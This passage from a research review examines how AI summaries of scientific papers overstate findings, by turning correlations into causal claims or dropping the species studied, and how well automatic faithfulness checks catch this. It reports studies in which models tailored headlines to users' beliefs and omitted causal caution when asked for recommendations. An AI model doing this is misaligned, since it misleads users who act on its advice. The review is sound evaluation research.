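In the 2024 work, all three models wrote causal headlines more often when the prompt implied that the user believed the relationship was causal. The effect was largest for GPT-4o-Mini, whose rate rose by 17%, and moderate for the other two. *Narrative License*, a newer project page from Isch's group at the Computational Social Science Lab, similarly reports that models can describe the same paper differently depending on the user's attitudes and beliefs. A grader who tests a model only with neutral requests would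 miss these effects.

### When models leave out causal caution

Models can usually identify the reasons for caution, even when they don't mention them. For *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) wrote six scenarios in which a company's use of AI coincided with a good result, such as faster report writing or fewer meetings, but the evidence was too weak to show a cause. In one version of the prompt, Okumura asked for an academic examination "from the perspective of causal relationships", and in the other, for management advice based on the same data.

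Claude Opus 4.7 scored all 480 responses from 0 to 3. A response counted as cautious if it scored at least 2, which required it to name a specific problem, such as a confounder or reverse causation. Okumura scored 50 of the responses without seeing the model's scores and agreed with 90% of them (kappa 0.79). All 50 were advice from Claude Opus 4.7 itself, so the check provides little evidence about its scores for other models' responses.

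| Model | Cautious when asked for academic examination | Cautious when asked for advice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% |

The share of cautious responses varied widely with how the user asked for advice. In one scenario, the user asked how to judge whether the company should adopt AI, and 34 of 40 responses were cautious. In the other five, the user wanted a concrete recommendation or help justifying one, and only 1 of the 200 responses was cautious. Okumura noticed this split only after seeing the results, and because only one scenario asked an open question, the effect of the question can't be separated from the effect of the topic.

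In a second experiment, Okumura followed the models' advice with another prompt: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." The prompt named no particular problem, but the share of cautious responses rose to 73.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 93.3–100% for the other models. The models evidently had the relevant knowledge but had not used it in their first responses. Okumura suggests that training for helpfulness suppresses caution when a user wants a recommendation, but did not compare models with and without such training.

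Part of the gap between the academic and practical settings may come from the academic prompt, which included an instruction to think about causal relationships. The experiment also tested advice, not summaries, and its scale measures whether a response volunteers reasons for doubt. A faithful summary such as "companies that used AI held fewer meetings" would have failed because it gives none. The results therefore don't estimate how often summaries overstate a cause. They do fit the finding that asking for real-world significance makes summaries more causal, and they suggest that a summary is more likely to overstate a cause when the user plans to act on it.

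### Why might caution help when a request for accuracy does not?

Asking for caution sharply reduced causal claims in the 2026 follow-up, whereas asking for accuracy made summaries more likely to contain broad conclusions in Peters and Chin-Yee's 2025 study. The two teams counted different things, which may explain part of this conflict. The sentence "Coffee intake is associated with fewer strokes" would pass the 2026 test because it contains no causal verb, but it would fail the 2025 test if the abstract said "was associated". A model that responded to both requests by writing this sentence would seem to improve on one test and get worse on the other.

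The requests may also have worked differently. A request for accuracy may not change "coffee prevents stroke" if the model already treats that sentence as a fair reading of the study. A request for caution may bring up the textbook warning that correlation is not causation, but no equally famous rule warns against the present tense. The success of Okumura's one-line reminder fits this idea.

Researchers could test these guesses by giving the same models both requests, with the same mix of trials and observational studies. They could then code the causal verb, tense and population of each finding separately.

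## Do summaries keep track of who or what was studied?

A summary can use a suitable verb and tense and still apply a finding to the wrong population. The most extreme form is presenting a result from mice as a result about people. Milder forms replace a particular group of patients with a broader one, or extend a result from part of the sample to all of it. The table gives four cases, starting with the most extreme. The AI summaries about raloxifene and ureteral stones come from *FactPICO* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The other two are invented, although the vaccine trial is real.

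| Change | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Species changed | A drug reduced brain damage after a stroke in mice. | The drug reduces brain damage in stroke patients. |
| Species omitted | The study tested whether raloxifene protects the bones of diabetes-prone rats. | Raloxifene is a medicine that can help prevent diabetes from causing weak bones. |
| Patient group widened | The 84 patients had stones 5 to 10 mm wide in the tube between kidney and bladder. | They studied two groups of people who all had this treatment. |
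| Subgroup dropped | Of the smokers who got a nicotine vaccine, the 30% with the strongest antibody response quit more often than smokers who got a placebo. | The vaccine helps smokers quit. |

In the summary about stones, "people" refers to the participants, so it is not a generic, but readers can't tell from the word what condition the participants had.

In the vaccine trial, 24.6% of the strong responders stayed off cigarettes for eight weeks, compared with 12.0% of the placebo group. The abstract reports higher rates only for strong responders and for smokers who received five of the larger doses. But its conclusion, that the vaccine "is associated with higher continuous abstinence rates", mentions neither group. A summary that repeated this conclusion would match that sentence of the abstract but be broader than the results.

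### Alzheimer's papers that leave out the mice

Readers of medical research usually assume that a study was about people unless the text names another species. Triunfol and Gouveia (2021), in *What's not in the news headlines or titles of Alzheimer disease articles?*, examined how often researchers themselves leave the species out. Of 623 open-access papers from 2018 and 2019 on Alzheimer's research in mice, 218 (35%) had titles that did not mention mice, rodents or animals. The 35% is approximate because they removed from this group studies that also used human samples, but describe no such screening for the other papers.

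The next table compares the attention that the two groups of papers received.

| | Title mentions mice | Title omits mice |
|---|---|---|
| News stories per paper with any coverage | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Headlines that mention mice | 46% | 10% |
| Headlines that mention mice, excluding copies of the paper's title | 20% | 14% |
| Tweets per paper | 9.7 | 18.8 |

The gap between 46% and 10% comes mostly from one website, Alzforum, which lists new papers under their original titles. Without copied titles, the gap shrinks to six percentage points. That gap is still statistically significant, but the test treats every story as independent, and the 70 headlines behind the 14% came from only 18 papers. The evidence that titles influence journalists is therefore weak. Papers without mice in the title may also have drawn more attention for other reasons, such as their topics.

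The 20% figure is more relevant to AI summaries. Even when the paper's title mentioned mice, four out of five newly written headlines left them out. People who condense animal research to one line often omit the species, so a fair test of AI models would compare them with human writers given the same space.

The problem also occurs outside Alzheimer's research. A blog post from PLOS, which published the study, criticizes another news release for the headline "Plant-based diet protects from hypertension, preeclampsia", which does not name a species.

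### How often do animal results lead to treatments?

Leaving out the species matters because few treatments tested in animals are later approved for people. In *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*, Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024) examined 281 treatments first tested in animals at least ten years earlier. Half had reached a human study, 40% a randomized trial, and 5% regulatory approval. The approval rate was 20% for cancer treatments but 1% for treatments of circulatory diseases, including stroke.

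A more recent review, *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues, 2026), found a similarly low rate by a stricter measure. It covered 1,257 studies of treatments for acute injuries in rodents and rabbits. Only 3 of 83 drugs (3.6%) won approval as new treatments for the injury studied in animals. All 83 had already reached human trials, so the rate among all drugs tested in animals is probably lower.

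A low approval rate does not mean nearly all animal results are wrong for humans, because half of the treatments in Ineichen and colleagues' review never reached a human study, and a drug can work but fail because of side effects or cost. The review also reports 86% "concordance" between positive animal and human results, but this figure compares the shares of animal and human studies with positive results, so it is not the probability that a particular animal result will hold in people.

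Even *The 5% Problem*, a paper about the 5% figure, wrongly presents it as the approval rate for "interventions that succeed in animal studies". Ineichen and colleagues counted treatments that researchers had tested in animals, whether or not the treatments succeeded.

Given these rates, a reader who knows that the invented stroke drug was tested in mice has good reason to doubt that it will ever reach patients. The summary "the drug reduces brain damage after a stroke" leaves out the mice, so its readers miss this reason for doubt. Even naming the species does not reveal every difference between the animals and patients. Ineichen and colleagues note that researchers often test stroke treatments on young, healthy animals, while most stroke patients are old and have several illnesses.

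### How often do models lose the population?

Nobody seems to have counted how often AI summaries of animal research omit the species or replace it with humans. Peters and Chin-Yee did not code for species, and the Cardiff rates for press releases are no substitute, because press officers sometimes had their own reasons for not mentioning animals. A simple way to count directly would be to give several models the same animal abstracts and record whether each summary names the species, omits it or refers to patients.

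The closest evidence comes from summaries of clinical research. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating large language models on medical evidence summarization*, had GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT summarize abstracts of Cochrane Reviews, which combine the available studies on a medical question. One expert in each of six fields checked the summaries. Some summaries left out a detail about the people studied. For example, a summary of a review of antipsychotic drugs did not specify the type of dementia, which made the conclusion too general.

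The experts found no case in which a wrong or missing attribute could have harmed a patient. This is limited reassurance, because the sample was small and Tang and colleagues put missing populations in a separate category, incompleteness, which they did consider a possible cause of harm. In the best of their three setups, fewer than 10% of the summaries contained factual inconsistencies of any type.

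Joseph and colleagues measured the loss of population details more directly. They had GPT-4, Llama-2 and Alpaca write plain-language summaries of 115 abstracts, nearly all of them about randomized trials. Two medical students rated how well each of the 345 summaries described the population, the treatment, the comparison group, the measured outcomes and the results, from 1 (missing) to 4 (accurate). Population had the lowest average rating of the five for both GPT-4 (3.12) and Alpaca (3.30). Alpaca scored higher overall, but it mostly copied from the abstracts and simplified little.

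These ratings exaggerate how often the models broadened a finding, because the students also marked summaries down for omitting the number of participants, which does not change whom a result covers. GPT-4 was told to use language a fifth grader could understand, which may explain some of the lost detail. The students agreed only moderately about the population (kappa 0.56), which suggests they differed over which details a summary must keep.

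Newer evidence shows how models describe participants when a user asks about them. Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *MAPLE*, asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to describe the participants in 152 trials of treatments for melanoma, a skin cancer. They compared the answers with a medical student's descriptions, which had to include at least the number of participants and their disease. The average F1 score was 66.7%. F1 combines the share of the student's description that the model included with the share of the model's answer that the student's description supported.

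However, a third of the descriptions were not necessarily wrong. If the reference says "563 patients with metastatic melanoma", a model that correctly adds that they had received no earlier treatment gets a lower score. The test also gives little indication of how often models omit the population from ordinary summaries, because the prompt asked for it.

### Comparing populations automatically

*Characterizing the spread of exaggerated news content over social media* (2018) describes a simple check, based on the Cardiff scheme, that labels the research paper and the news text as human or non-human and compares the labels. But the human label also covers studies "intended for humans", so a mouse study of a stroke drug might get the same label as a trial in patients. The check also can't detect a change from patients with ureteral stones to "people", because both are human.

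A more detailed check would compare the populations in a claim pair, which is a finding as stated in the source next to the same finding as stated in the summary. It could work as follows:

1. Match each finding in the summary with the same finding in the source.
2. Extract the species, disease, age, sex and any subgroup from the source. If the sentence with the result does not give them, look for them in the title and methods.
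3. Extract the same details from the summary, including any that an earlier sentence gave.
4. Compare the details one by one. The summary's term may be the same, narrower, broader, different or missing. "Animals" is broader than "mice", for example, because it includes them.
5. Flag every detail that is broader, different or missing.

In the source for the stroke drug, the species is mice and the condition is stroke. The table shows how the check would handle four possible summaries.

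| Summary | Species in the summary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| In mice, the drug reduced brain damage after a stroke. | Mice | Same, no flag |
| In animals, the drug reduced brain damage after a stroke. | Animals | Broader, flag |
| The drug reduces brain damage after a stroke. | None | Missing, flag |
| The drug reduces brain damage in stroke patients. | Humans | Different, flag |

The first summary passes even though it omits the number of mice (30), because sample size affects how certain the result is, not which animals it covers. For animal research, the check could also include the strain. Vasu, Doneva and Ineichen (2026), in *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence*, describe a database that already records species, strain and sex for animal studies. The 13 specialists they interviewed valued AI for extracting such details but were more cautious about letting it judge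 the evidence.

Programs that extract study details from papers also make mistakes. According to *The emergence of Large Language Models (LLM) as a tool in literature* (2024), an older program that extracted populations, treatments and outcomes from animal research had an F1 score of 71%. Language models seem to do better on some details. In *From archive to resource* (2026), a model that extracted ten types of information from 202 reports of animal studies was nearly perfect on several of those types. Its F1 score for the animals' supplier was only 79%, and one type of error was treating "Mauritian" in "Mauritian cynomolgus monkeys" as a supplier's name. A program could similarly mistake "humanized mice", which carry human genes, for human subjects.

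Joseph and colleagues tested a version of the whole method. GPT-4 first extracted the population from the abstract and the summary, then rated how well they matched. Its ratings correlated at 0.43 with the medical students' ratings, where 1 would mean identical rankings. When GPT-4 compared the full texts without first extracting the population, the correlation was 0.36. Both figures are low, and GPT-4 could be too lenient. In one case, it identified the word "adult" as missing from a summary but wrote that this "doesn't seem to be crucial information". Current models would probably do better.

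The result of the check also depends on whether it uses the abstract or the full text. Tang and colleagues describe a summary that said the patients had "recent" and "severe" narrowing of the arteries in the brain. The abstract supported neither word, but the full review did mention severity.

### Why a missing species is harder to grade than a wrong one

"The drug reduces brain damage in stroke patients" misstates the mouse study regardless of what else is in the summary. "The drug reduced brain damage" might be harmless, because readers will know the result is about mice if the title is "Mouse study of a stroke drug" or the previous sentence mentions 30 mice. The raloxifene summary has the same ambiguity, since the rats may appear in another sentence. The medical students objected to something else in the quoted sentence, which presented as fact what the study had only set out to test.

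Carrying the species over from an earlier sentence works in the simplest cases. It fails if the summary mentions both a mouse experiment and a small human trial, then adds "the drug reduced brain damage" without specifying which study found this. It also fails if readers never see the earlier sentence. In a news release that PLOS quotes, Triunfol said that most people read only news headlines. A sentence that is clear in its paragraph can therefore mislead as a headline or search result, so a grader needs to know how much of the summary readers will see.

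A grader also has to decide which missing details matter, since every summary leaves some out. The species nearly always matters in medical research, because readers will assume the subjects were human. A missing species should count as an error unless readers have already seen it in the title or an earlier sentence. A grader can reasonably judge other details, such as age or type of dementia, by whether leaving them out would lead readers to apply the result to people the study did not include.

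## Do general tests of faithfulness catch these errors?

Researchers have written many programs that check summaries against their sources, but they worked mostly with news articles and aimed to catch errors other than exaggeration. If the programs catch exaggeration anyway, a separate scheme for tense, scope and causal claims would be unnecessary.

### Lists of errors

Maynez and colleagues divided hallucinations, meaning content that the source does not support, into two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the source, as when one summary called Sadiq Khan, then a candidate for mayor of London, a former mayor. An extrinsic hallucination adds something the source doesn't contain, such as the year of the election. "Coffee prevents stroke" is both kinds, because it misstates how the source relates coffee to strokes and adds an effect the source never reports.

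Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, used a finer list. They had people check 2,250 summaries of news articles, sentence by sentence, for seven types of error. Five of these could apply to exaggeration:

- Predicate error: the verb or relation does not match the source.
- Entity error: the main people or things are wrong, or have the wrong attributes.
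- Circumstance error: a detail such as time, place or modality (for example, whether something is certain or only possible) is wrong.
- Discourse link error: the summary connects two statements wrongly, for instance as cause and effect.
- Out-of-article error: the information is not in the source.

The other two are wrong or unclear pronouns, and grammar too garbled to understand. Raters agreed more on whether a sentence contained an error (kappa = 0.58) than on the type of error (kappa = 0.39 for sentences that all three raters considered wrong).

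Both lists describe the mistakes of models that are now obsolete, but newer lists build on them. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) starts from the FRANK list and includes a category called "overclaim", taken from four papers published in 2024 and 2025. An overclaim exaggerates the scope, exclusivity or certainty of a scientific claim, as in "Cognitive behavioural therapy eliminates all symptoms of depression." *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) lists ten types of error in summaries of financial texts, including over-generalization, omission of qualifiers and causal fabrication.

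The table places each exaggeration in three of these lists, going by their definitions.

| Exaggeration | Maynez and colleagues | Pagnoni and colleagues | Pawar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Was associated" becomes "is associated" | Unclear | Circumstance error, if tense counts as time | No clear place |
| The nurses become coffee drinkers in general | Unclear | Entity error, if a missing detail counts as a wrong one | Over-generalization |
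| "Was associated with" becomes "prevents" | Unclear | Predicate error | Causal fabrication |
| Mice become patients | Extrinsic | Entity error | Entity swap |
| The summary omits the mice | Unclear | Entity error, if a missing detail counts as a wrong one | Over-generalization |
| A result becomes advice | Extrinsic | Out-of-article error | Unsupported inference |

Tense shifts are the hardest to classify. The 2026 list has a type called "temporal confusion", but it covers events in the wrong order or with the wrong date, not past results presented as if they always hold. The overclaim category clearly includes claims that are too broad, but its definition doesn't mention causal claims. "Coffee was associated with fewer strokes" and "coffee prevents stroke" can sound equally certain, so a measure of certainty may not distinguish them.

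Abu Ahmad and colleagues nonetheless measured certainty, because they found no automatic test for overclaiming. They asked 18 models to write paragraphs about scientific topics, then used a program to rate how certain the wording sounded, from 1 to 6. Every model averaged between 4.7 and 5. The median was 4.87 for models tuned on scientific data and 4.84 for general ones. The researchers did not check whether these ratings match human judgments of overclaiming. The models also wrote without a source, so the ratings don't measure whether they exaggerated one.

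### How the automatic tests work

An entailment model compares two texts and estimates the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). To check a summary, a program typically pairs the source with each summary sentence and averages the entailment probabilities. "These nurses had fewer strokes" does not entail "coffee prevents stroke" or "coffee drinkers have fewer strokes", so a perfect entailment model would rate both claims as neutral and give them low scores.

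Real entailment models may accept both sentences because they learn from labeled examples rather than rules of logic, and those examples may contain few exaggerations. FactCC, one of the checkers in the FRANK study, learned from news summaries with four types of artificial mistakes, such as swapped pronouns. A model trained this way may learn to accept any sentence with the right subject and direction of effect, such as "coffee prevents stroke."

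Question-answering tests take a less direct route:

1. A model writes questions that the summary answers, such as "What does coffee prevent?"
2. Another model answers the same questions from the source.
3. The program compares the two sets of answers.

The question already assumes that coffee prevents something, so a model looking for an answer in the nurses' study will probably reply "strokes", and the summary will pass. Maynez and colleagues observed this kind of failure. One summary with unsupported content about a coal mine led to the question "What type of mine has collapsed?", and the test found the matching answer, "coal", in the article. A question such as "Who had fewer strokes?" could reveal that the summary had replaced the nurses with coffee drinkers, so the result depends on which questions the model writes.

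Other programs split a text into small facts and report the share that a trusted source supports. The best-known example is FActScore, built for biographies. Suppose a summary says that researchers followed 412 nurses for six years and found that coffee prevents stroke. The program might split this into three facts: the study included 412 nurses, it lasted six years, and coffee prevents stroke. If it rejects only the last one, the summary scores 67%. If the summary added seven accurate details about the study, it would score 90% with the same exaggeration.

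Splitting can also create an exaggeration. "Among the nurses, higher coffee intake was associated with fewer strokes" might become "higher coffee intake was associated with fewer strokes", which is broader than the summary's claim. The verdicts can be unreliable even without this problem. When people checked a sample of the claims in Abu Ahmad and colleagues' study, the verdicts of an open-source version of FActScore matched theirs 61% of the time (kappa 0.05). Those of VeriScore, a similar program that searches the web for evidence, matched 69% of the time (kappa 0.27). The people agreed with one another only slightly more often, at 72%.

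The last method is a model judge, which receives the source, the summary and instructions. A judge told only to check whether the summary is consistent with its source has to decide whether "prevents" is a fair paraphrase of "was associated with". More specific instructions leave less room for doubt. Pawar and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 definitions of their ten error types and had it quote each faulty claim, name the type and explain the verdict. A judge with these instructions should flag both "coffee prevents stroke" and "coffee drinkers have fewer strokes", though the instructions don't cover changes of tense. SmoothScore also uses a judge with instructions written for overstatement.

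### Do the tests agree with people?

In early comparisons, entailment tests agreed with human raters more closely than question-answering tests did. Maynez and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between entailment scores and human judgments of faithfulness, compared with 0.04 for question answering and 0.16 to 0.20 for measures of similarity to a reference summary. The FRANK study found lower correlations for entailment, at 0.20 for FactCC and 0.16 for another entailment checker. Correlations for the two question-answering tests were again near zero, at 0.00 and 0.06.

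The question-answering tests did especially badly on errors that involve links between sentences, possibly because most of their questions are about people and things. FactCC was the best at detecting errors within a single statement. Changing "was associated with" to "prevents" would be an error of this kind, but so are much cruder errors, such as saying that a regulator rejected a vaccine it had approved. The result therefore doesn't show that FactCC would detect a stronger verb.

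Researchers can test a faithfulness measure more precisely by altering a summary and checking whether its score falls. Guo, August and colleagues (2023) did this in *APPLS* with summaries of biomedical abstracts. To make the summaries unfaithful, they increased numbers by 1 to 5, replaced verbs with their opposites, swapped medical terms and negated sentences. Standard measures such as word overlap and question answering responded inconsistently. GPT-4 did better at assessing faithfulness when asked for a score from 0 to 100.

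None of these alterations resembles a tense shift, a generic claim or a causal overstatement. As a control, Guo and colleagues replaced verbs with synonyms, which should lower the score less than replacing them with opposites does. "Prevents" is neither a synonym nor an opposite of "is associated with", so the experiment doesn't show how GPT-4 would score that change.

The same study used GPT-4 to rewrite sentences in plainer language, and treated this as a change in simplicity rather than faithfulness. Two biologists rated the faithfulness of the rewritten text as neutral or better in 95% of cases. This suggests that gross errors were rare, but later experiments found that asking for plain language leads to more causal language in AI summaries. If a rewritten sentence had gained a causal verb and a test lowered its faithfulness score, the test would seem to be reacting to the simpler style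 rather than to the new causal claim.

*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) has a similar weakness. Its researchers had GPT-4o rewrite summaries in seven ways meant to preserve their meaning, including paraphrase and simplification. They then used an entailment model to check for errors and found few contradictions after most kinds of rewriting. They describe this as only a sanity check. It would miss exaggerations, such as changing "the nurses had fewer strokes" to "coffee drinkers have fewer strokes", because the two sentences don't contradict each other.

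### FaithBench

The examples closest to exaggeration come from *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of AI summaries in which people labeled the unsupported passages. "Unwanted" passages are clear errors. "Benign" passages are not in the source, but readers would accept them because of common knowledge or reasoning. "Questionable" passages are ones people may disagree about. The first example below is from a real summary, and the others are from the label definitions.

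| Source | Summary | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Police said inquiries "were ongoing" | Police are "currently conducting" inquiries | Questionable |
| I ate a lot for lunch. | Overeating causes obesity. | Benign |
| Penguins cannot fly. | No birds can fly. | Unwanted |
| The Earth was believed flat. | The Earth was flat. | Unwanted |

The second example turns a remark about one meal into a general causal claim, yet it gets the mildest label because the claim is true. By the same reasoning, "coffee prevents stroke" would be benign to a rater who believes it and unwanted to one who doesn't. This standard mixes faithfulness with factuality. Bao and colleagues counted only questionable and unwanted passages as hallucinations, so a program being tested would lose points for flagging the sentence about obesity.

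Bao and colleagues tested 12 detectors, including entailment models and model judges. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hallucinated summaries a detector catches and the share of acceptable ones it passes. Guessing would give 50%, and the best detector, GPT-4 Turbo, reached 58%. This understates how well the detectors work in general, because the researchers deliberately chose summaries on which popular detectors had disagreed.

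*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports a better result on FaithBench, where a small model, Qwen-2.5 7B, reached 72% with FaithJudge, a prompting method that shows the judge human-labeled examples. But the examples can teach a judge to treat causal claims that are true but missing from the source as benign. Raters often disagreed about what was questionable or benign, so the labels are least reliable for the borderline cases that most resemble exaggeration.

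### Detecting errors without the source

Pawar and colleagues used their ten error types to create difficult financial texts. For over-generalization, they had a language model limit each claim to a particular region, period or group of clients. A text might say that use of digital advice tools rose 12% among retail clients in Asia and the Pacific in one quarter. A summary that left out those limits would report a 12% rise everywhere. For causal fabrication, the texts placed two related events side by side without saying that one caused the other.

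The detectors in this study did not use the source texts. Some measured how much ten summaries of the same text by the same model differed in meaning, on the theory that hallucinated details vary from one summary to the next. In 99% of the cases with a hallucination, all ten summaries counted as having the same meaning, so the standard version of this measure was zero. Other methods used the probabilities the model assigned to its words. For summaries by GPT-5.4, the 13 methods scored between 0.41 and 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of faithful and unfaithful summaries.

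A model that habitually broadens findings would produce this pattern, because it would make the same mistake every time. The program that compared the summaries may also have missed differences, because it grouped texts by overall similarity and could treat a summary that mentioned the region as having the same meaning as one that left it out. Pawar and colleagues did not report separate results for each type of error, and GPT-4.1 supplied the labels, so the study can't show how well the methods detect over-generalization. It does suggest that repeated sampling is a poor substitute for comparing a summary with its source.

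### What low entailment scores mean

In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) applied an entailment model to 1,800 clinical trial summaries written for doctors, patients and insurers. The average entailment probability was 0.16 for GPT-4o, 0.17 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Williams concludes that the trial records only weakly support most sentences in the summaries.

These scores do not mean that about 80% of the sentences were wrong. One person also rated 51 of the summaries on several scales from 1 (clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The average was 2.73 for statistical claims, 2.29 for the accuracy of numbers and results, and 1.55 for unsupported claims. The summaries did often go beyond the records, but they were closer to them than a score of 0.16 might suggest.

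Several harmless features could have lowered the entailment scores. For example, the prompts told the models to acknowledge missing data. "The record does not report side effects" may be correct, but a record that leaves out side effects does not entail it. The record would not entail explanations of medical terms for patients either. The entailment model also had to compare each sentence with a whole trial record, which is harder than comparing two sentences.

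A low score could still be useful if it identified the worse summaries. Entailment had a modest correlation of 0.30 with the overall human ratings (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.53). For unsupported claims, the category closest to exaggeration, the correlation was −0.06. Williams says this is because a plausible claim can get a high entailment score as long as it doesn't contradict the record. But such a claim should be rated neutral and so get a low entailment score. If the model rated it as entailed, that is a fault in the model, not in entailment as a standard.

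The small sample leaves other explanations open. If most summaries got a 1 or a 2 for unsupported claims, the ratings may have varied too little to show a correlation. Another result suggests that the entailment model did make mistakes. Summaries with higher contradiction scores got better human ratings for balanced reporting, although Williams presents the correlation as a sign that these scores detect one-sided reporting. Balanced summaries may mention more negative results, which the model may have mistaken for contradictions.

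In the same study, giving the models related research abstracts raised the average entailment probability by 0.0125, a small but statistically clear rise across 1,800 pairs of summaries. But the entailment score did not track unsupported claims, so the rise is not evidence that the models made fewer of them.

### What a specialized test would add

Even a perfect entailment test would give the same result for an invented side effect, a change of tense and a causal overstatement, because the source entails none of them. A specialized test would compare each claim in the summary with the matching claim in the source and show whether the tense, population, causal verb or species had changed. A developer could then see whether a model needs to keep the past tense or stop adding causal claims, and a reader could ignore the changes that matter less.

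A specialized test could also detect claims that are too weak. If a randomized trial found that a drug reduced brain damage in mice, "the drug was linked to less brain damage in mice" understates the finding. An entailment test would accept it, because the stronger claim entails the weaker one. Maynez and colleagues point out that anyone can get a good score on such tests by copying the first sentence of the source, which the source always entails. To detect changes of scope, a program could run the entailment test in both directions. "All the nurses improved" entails "all the older nurses improved", but not the reverse, so the direction that fails shows which claim is broader. This would work less well for generics, which allow exceptions.

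Before relying on a specialized test, researchers would need to try it on summaries that differ in only one respect. *BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022) offers a model, with pairs of summaries in which one is faithful and the other has a single added error. In that study, the tests best at telling faithful summaries from unfaithful ones were often not the most consistent at giving the altered version of a pair a lower score. A similar collection for research findings could change "was associated" to "is associated" in one pair, "nurses" to "people" in another and "was associated with" to "prevents" in a third. It would also need harmless rewordings, so that a test could not succeed by flagging every change.

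## How can a program compare the strength of two claims?

To detect a causal overstatement, a program can compare the two versions of a finding in a claim pair: the source's (s) and the summary's (t). It gives each version a level on an ordered scale. If f is the rule that assigns the levels, there are three possible verdicts:

- f(t) > f(s): the summary exaggerates the finding.
- f(t) = f(s): both versions are equally strong.
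- f(t) < f(s): the summary understates the finding.

Most programs that compare the strength of claims use a shortened version of the Cardiff causal scale, with four levels: no relation (0), correlational (1), conditional causal (2) and causal (3). "Higher coffee intake was associated with fewer strokes" is correlational, so it scores 1.

| Claim in the summary | f(t) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The study recorded coffee intake and strokes. | 0 | Understatement |
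| Coffee is linked to fewer strokes. | 1 | Equal strength |
| Coffee might prevent stroke. | 2 | Exaggeration |
| Coffee prevents stroke. | 3 | Exaggeration |

The program compares only causal strength. "Higher coffee intake was associated with more strokes" also gets a 1, so the program would find no exaggeration in a summary that reversed the result.

*Determining the Credibility of Science Communication* (Augenstein, 2021) gives a real example. A press release said that players of rock paper scissors subconsciously copy each other's hand shapes, which makes a draw more likely. The abstract said only that a rock or scissors gesture by a player who could not see was "predictive of" imitation by the player who could. The scale captures the change from correlation to cause, but not the extension of the finding to all players and all three gestures.

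### The first classifiers

The early programs predate today's language models, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. *An NLP Analysis of Exaggerated Claims in Science News* (Li, Zhang and Yu, 2017) used the Cardiff team's codes and a support vector machine, an older method that classifies a text by the words it contains, and reached an F1 score of 0.72. The other scores for this scale are macro-F1, the average F1 score across all levels, which gives rare levels as much weight as common ones. A weakness of the Cardiff data is that they mostly contain the coders' paraphrases of the claims, not the original sentences.

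In *Detecting Causal Language Use in Science Findings*, Yu, Li and Wang (2019) labeled 3,061 sentences from the conclusions of medical abstracts. Words such as "associated with" and "predictor" marked a sentence as correlational. Verbs such as "reduce" and "lead to" marked it as causal, or as conditional causal if used with "may" or "might". Two annotators agreed almost perfectly on 30 abstracts (kappa 0.98), and one of them labeled the rest. The best program for classifying the sentences was based on BioBERT, a small language model trained on biomedical text. It had a macro-F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.72 for a support vector machine on the same sentences. Its lowest score was for conditional causal claims (0.82), which made up 7% of the data.

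About four in five of the program's 304 errors involved the "no relation" level. Some sentences contain causal words but report no finding, such as a remark that nurses' training "is critical to achieving positive results".

Such errors do more damage when a program compares two claims, since either label can be wrong. The published counts allow a rough estimate of how often the program would flag a faithful summary. It read correlational sentences correctly in 92.4% of cases, as "no relation" in 5.4%, and as conditional or causal in 2.2%. Suppose that the source and the summary both make a correlational claim, and that errors on the two sentences are independent. The program will report an exaggeration if it reads the source as "no relation" and the summary as anything higher, or if it reads the source correctly and the summary as causal:

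0.054 × 0.946 + 0.924 × 0.022 ≈ 0.07

So the program would wrongly flag about 7% of these pairs. Ignoring every pair in which either claim gets a 0 would reduce this to about 2%, but the program would then miss summaries that add a relation not found in the original.

Press releases are written differently from abstracts, so Yu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Correlation-to-Causation Exaggeration in Press Releases*, labeled another 2,076 sentences from the headlines and openings of releases. They then ran separate classifiers on the releases and abstracts in 16,431 pairs from 2008 to 2020. In 22% of pairs, the release made a direct causal claim from a correlational finding. This is close to the 19% that the Cardiff researchers found for 2011 when they counted only "can cause" and "causes". Universities exaggerated 1.5 times as often as journals, and the overall rate fell slightly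 over the period.

The labeled sentences in these two projects came from unrelated abstracts and press releases, so the researchers could measure how well a program labeled a single sentence, but not how well it detected exaggeration in a pair. Augenstein also objects that the programs relied on observational studies whose abstracts have a separate conclusion section, which makes the main claim much easier to find.

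### Testing programs on real pairs

*Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, by Dustin Wright and Isabelle Augenstein, supplied the missing test set of 663 sentence pairs, each with one sentence from an abstract and one from the press release about the same study. They built it by recovering the original sentences that the Cardiff team had coded. By the Cardiff labels, 144 releases exaggerated the claim, 406 matched it and 113 understated it.

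They compared two ways of using such data. A program can read both sentences and directly predict "exaggerates", "same" or "understates". Or it can assign a level to each sentence separately and compare the levels, as in the coffee example. The second method has the advantage of being able to learn from unpaired sentences.

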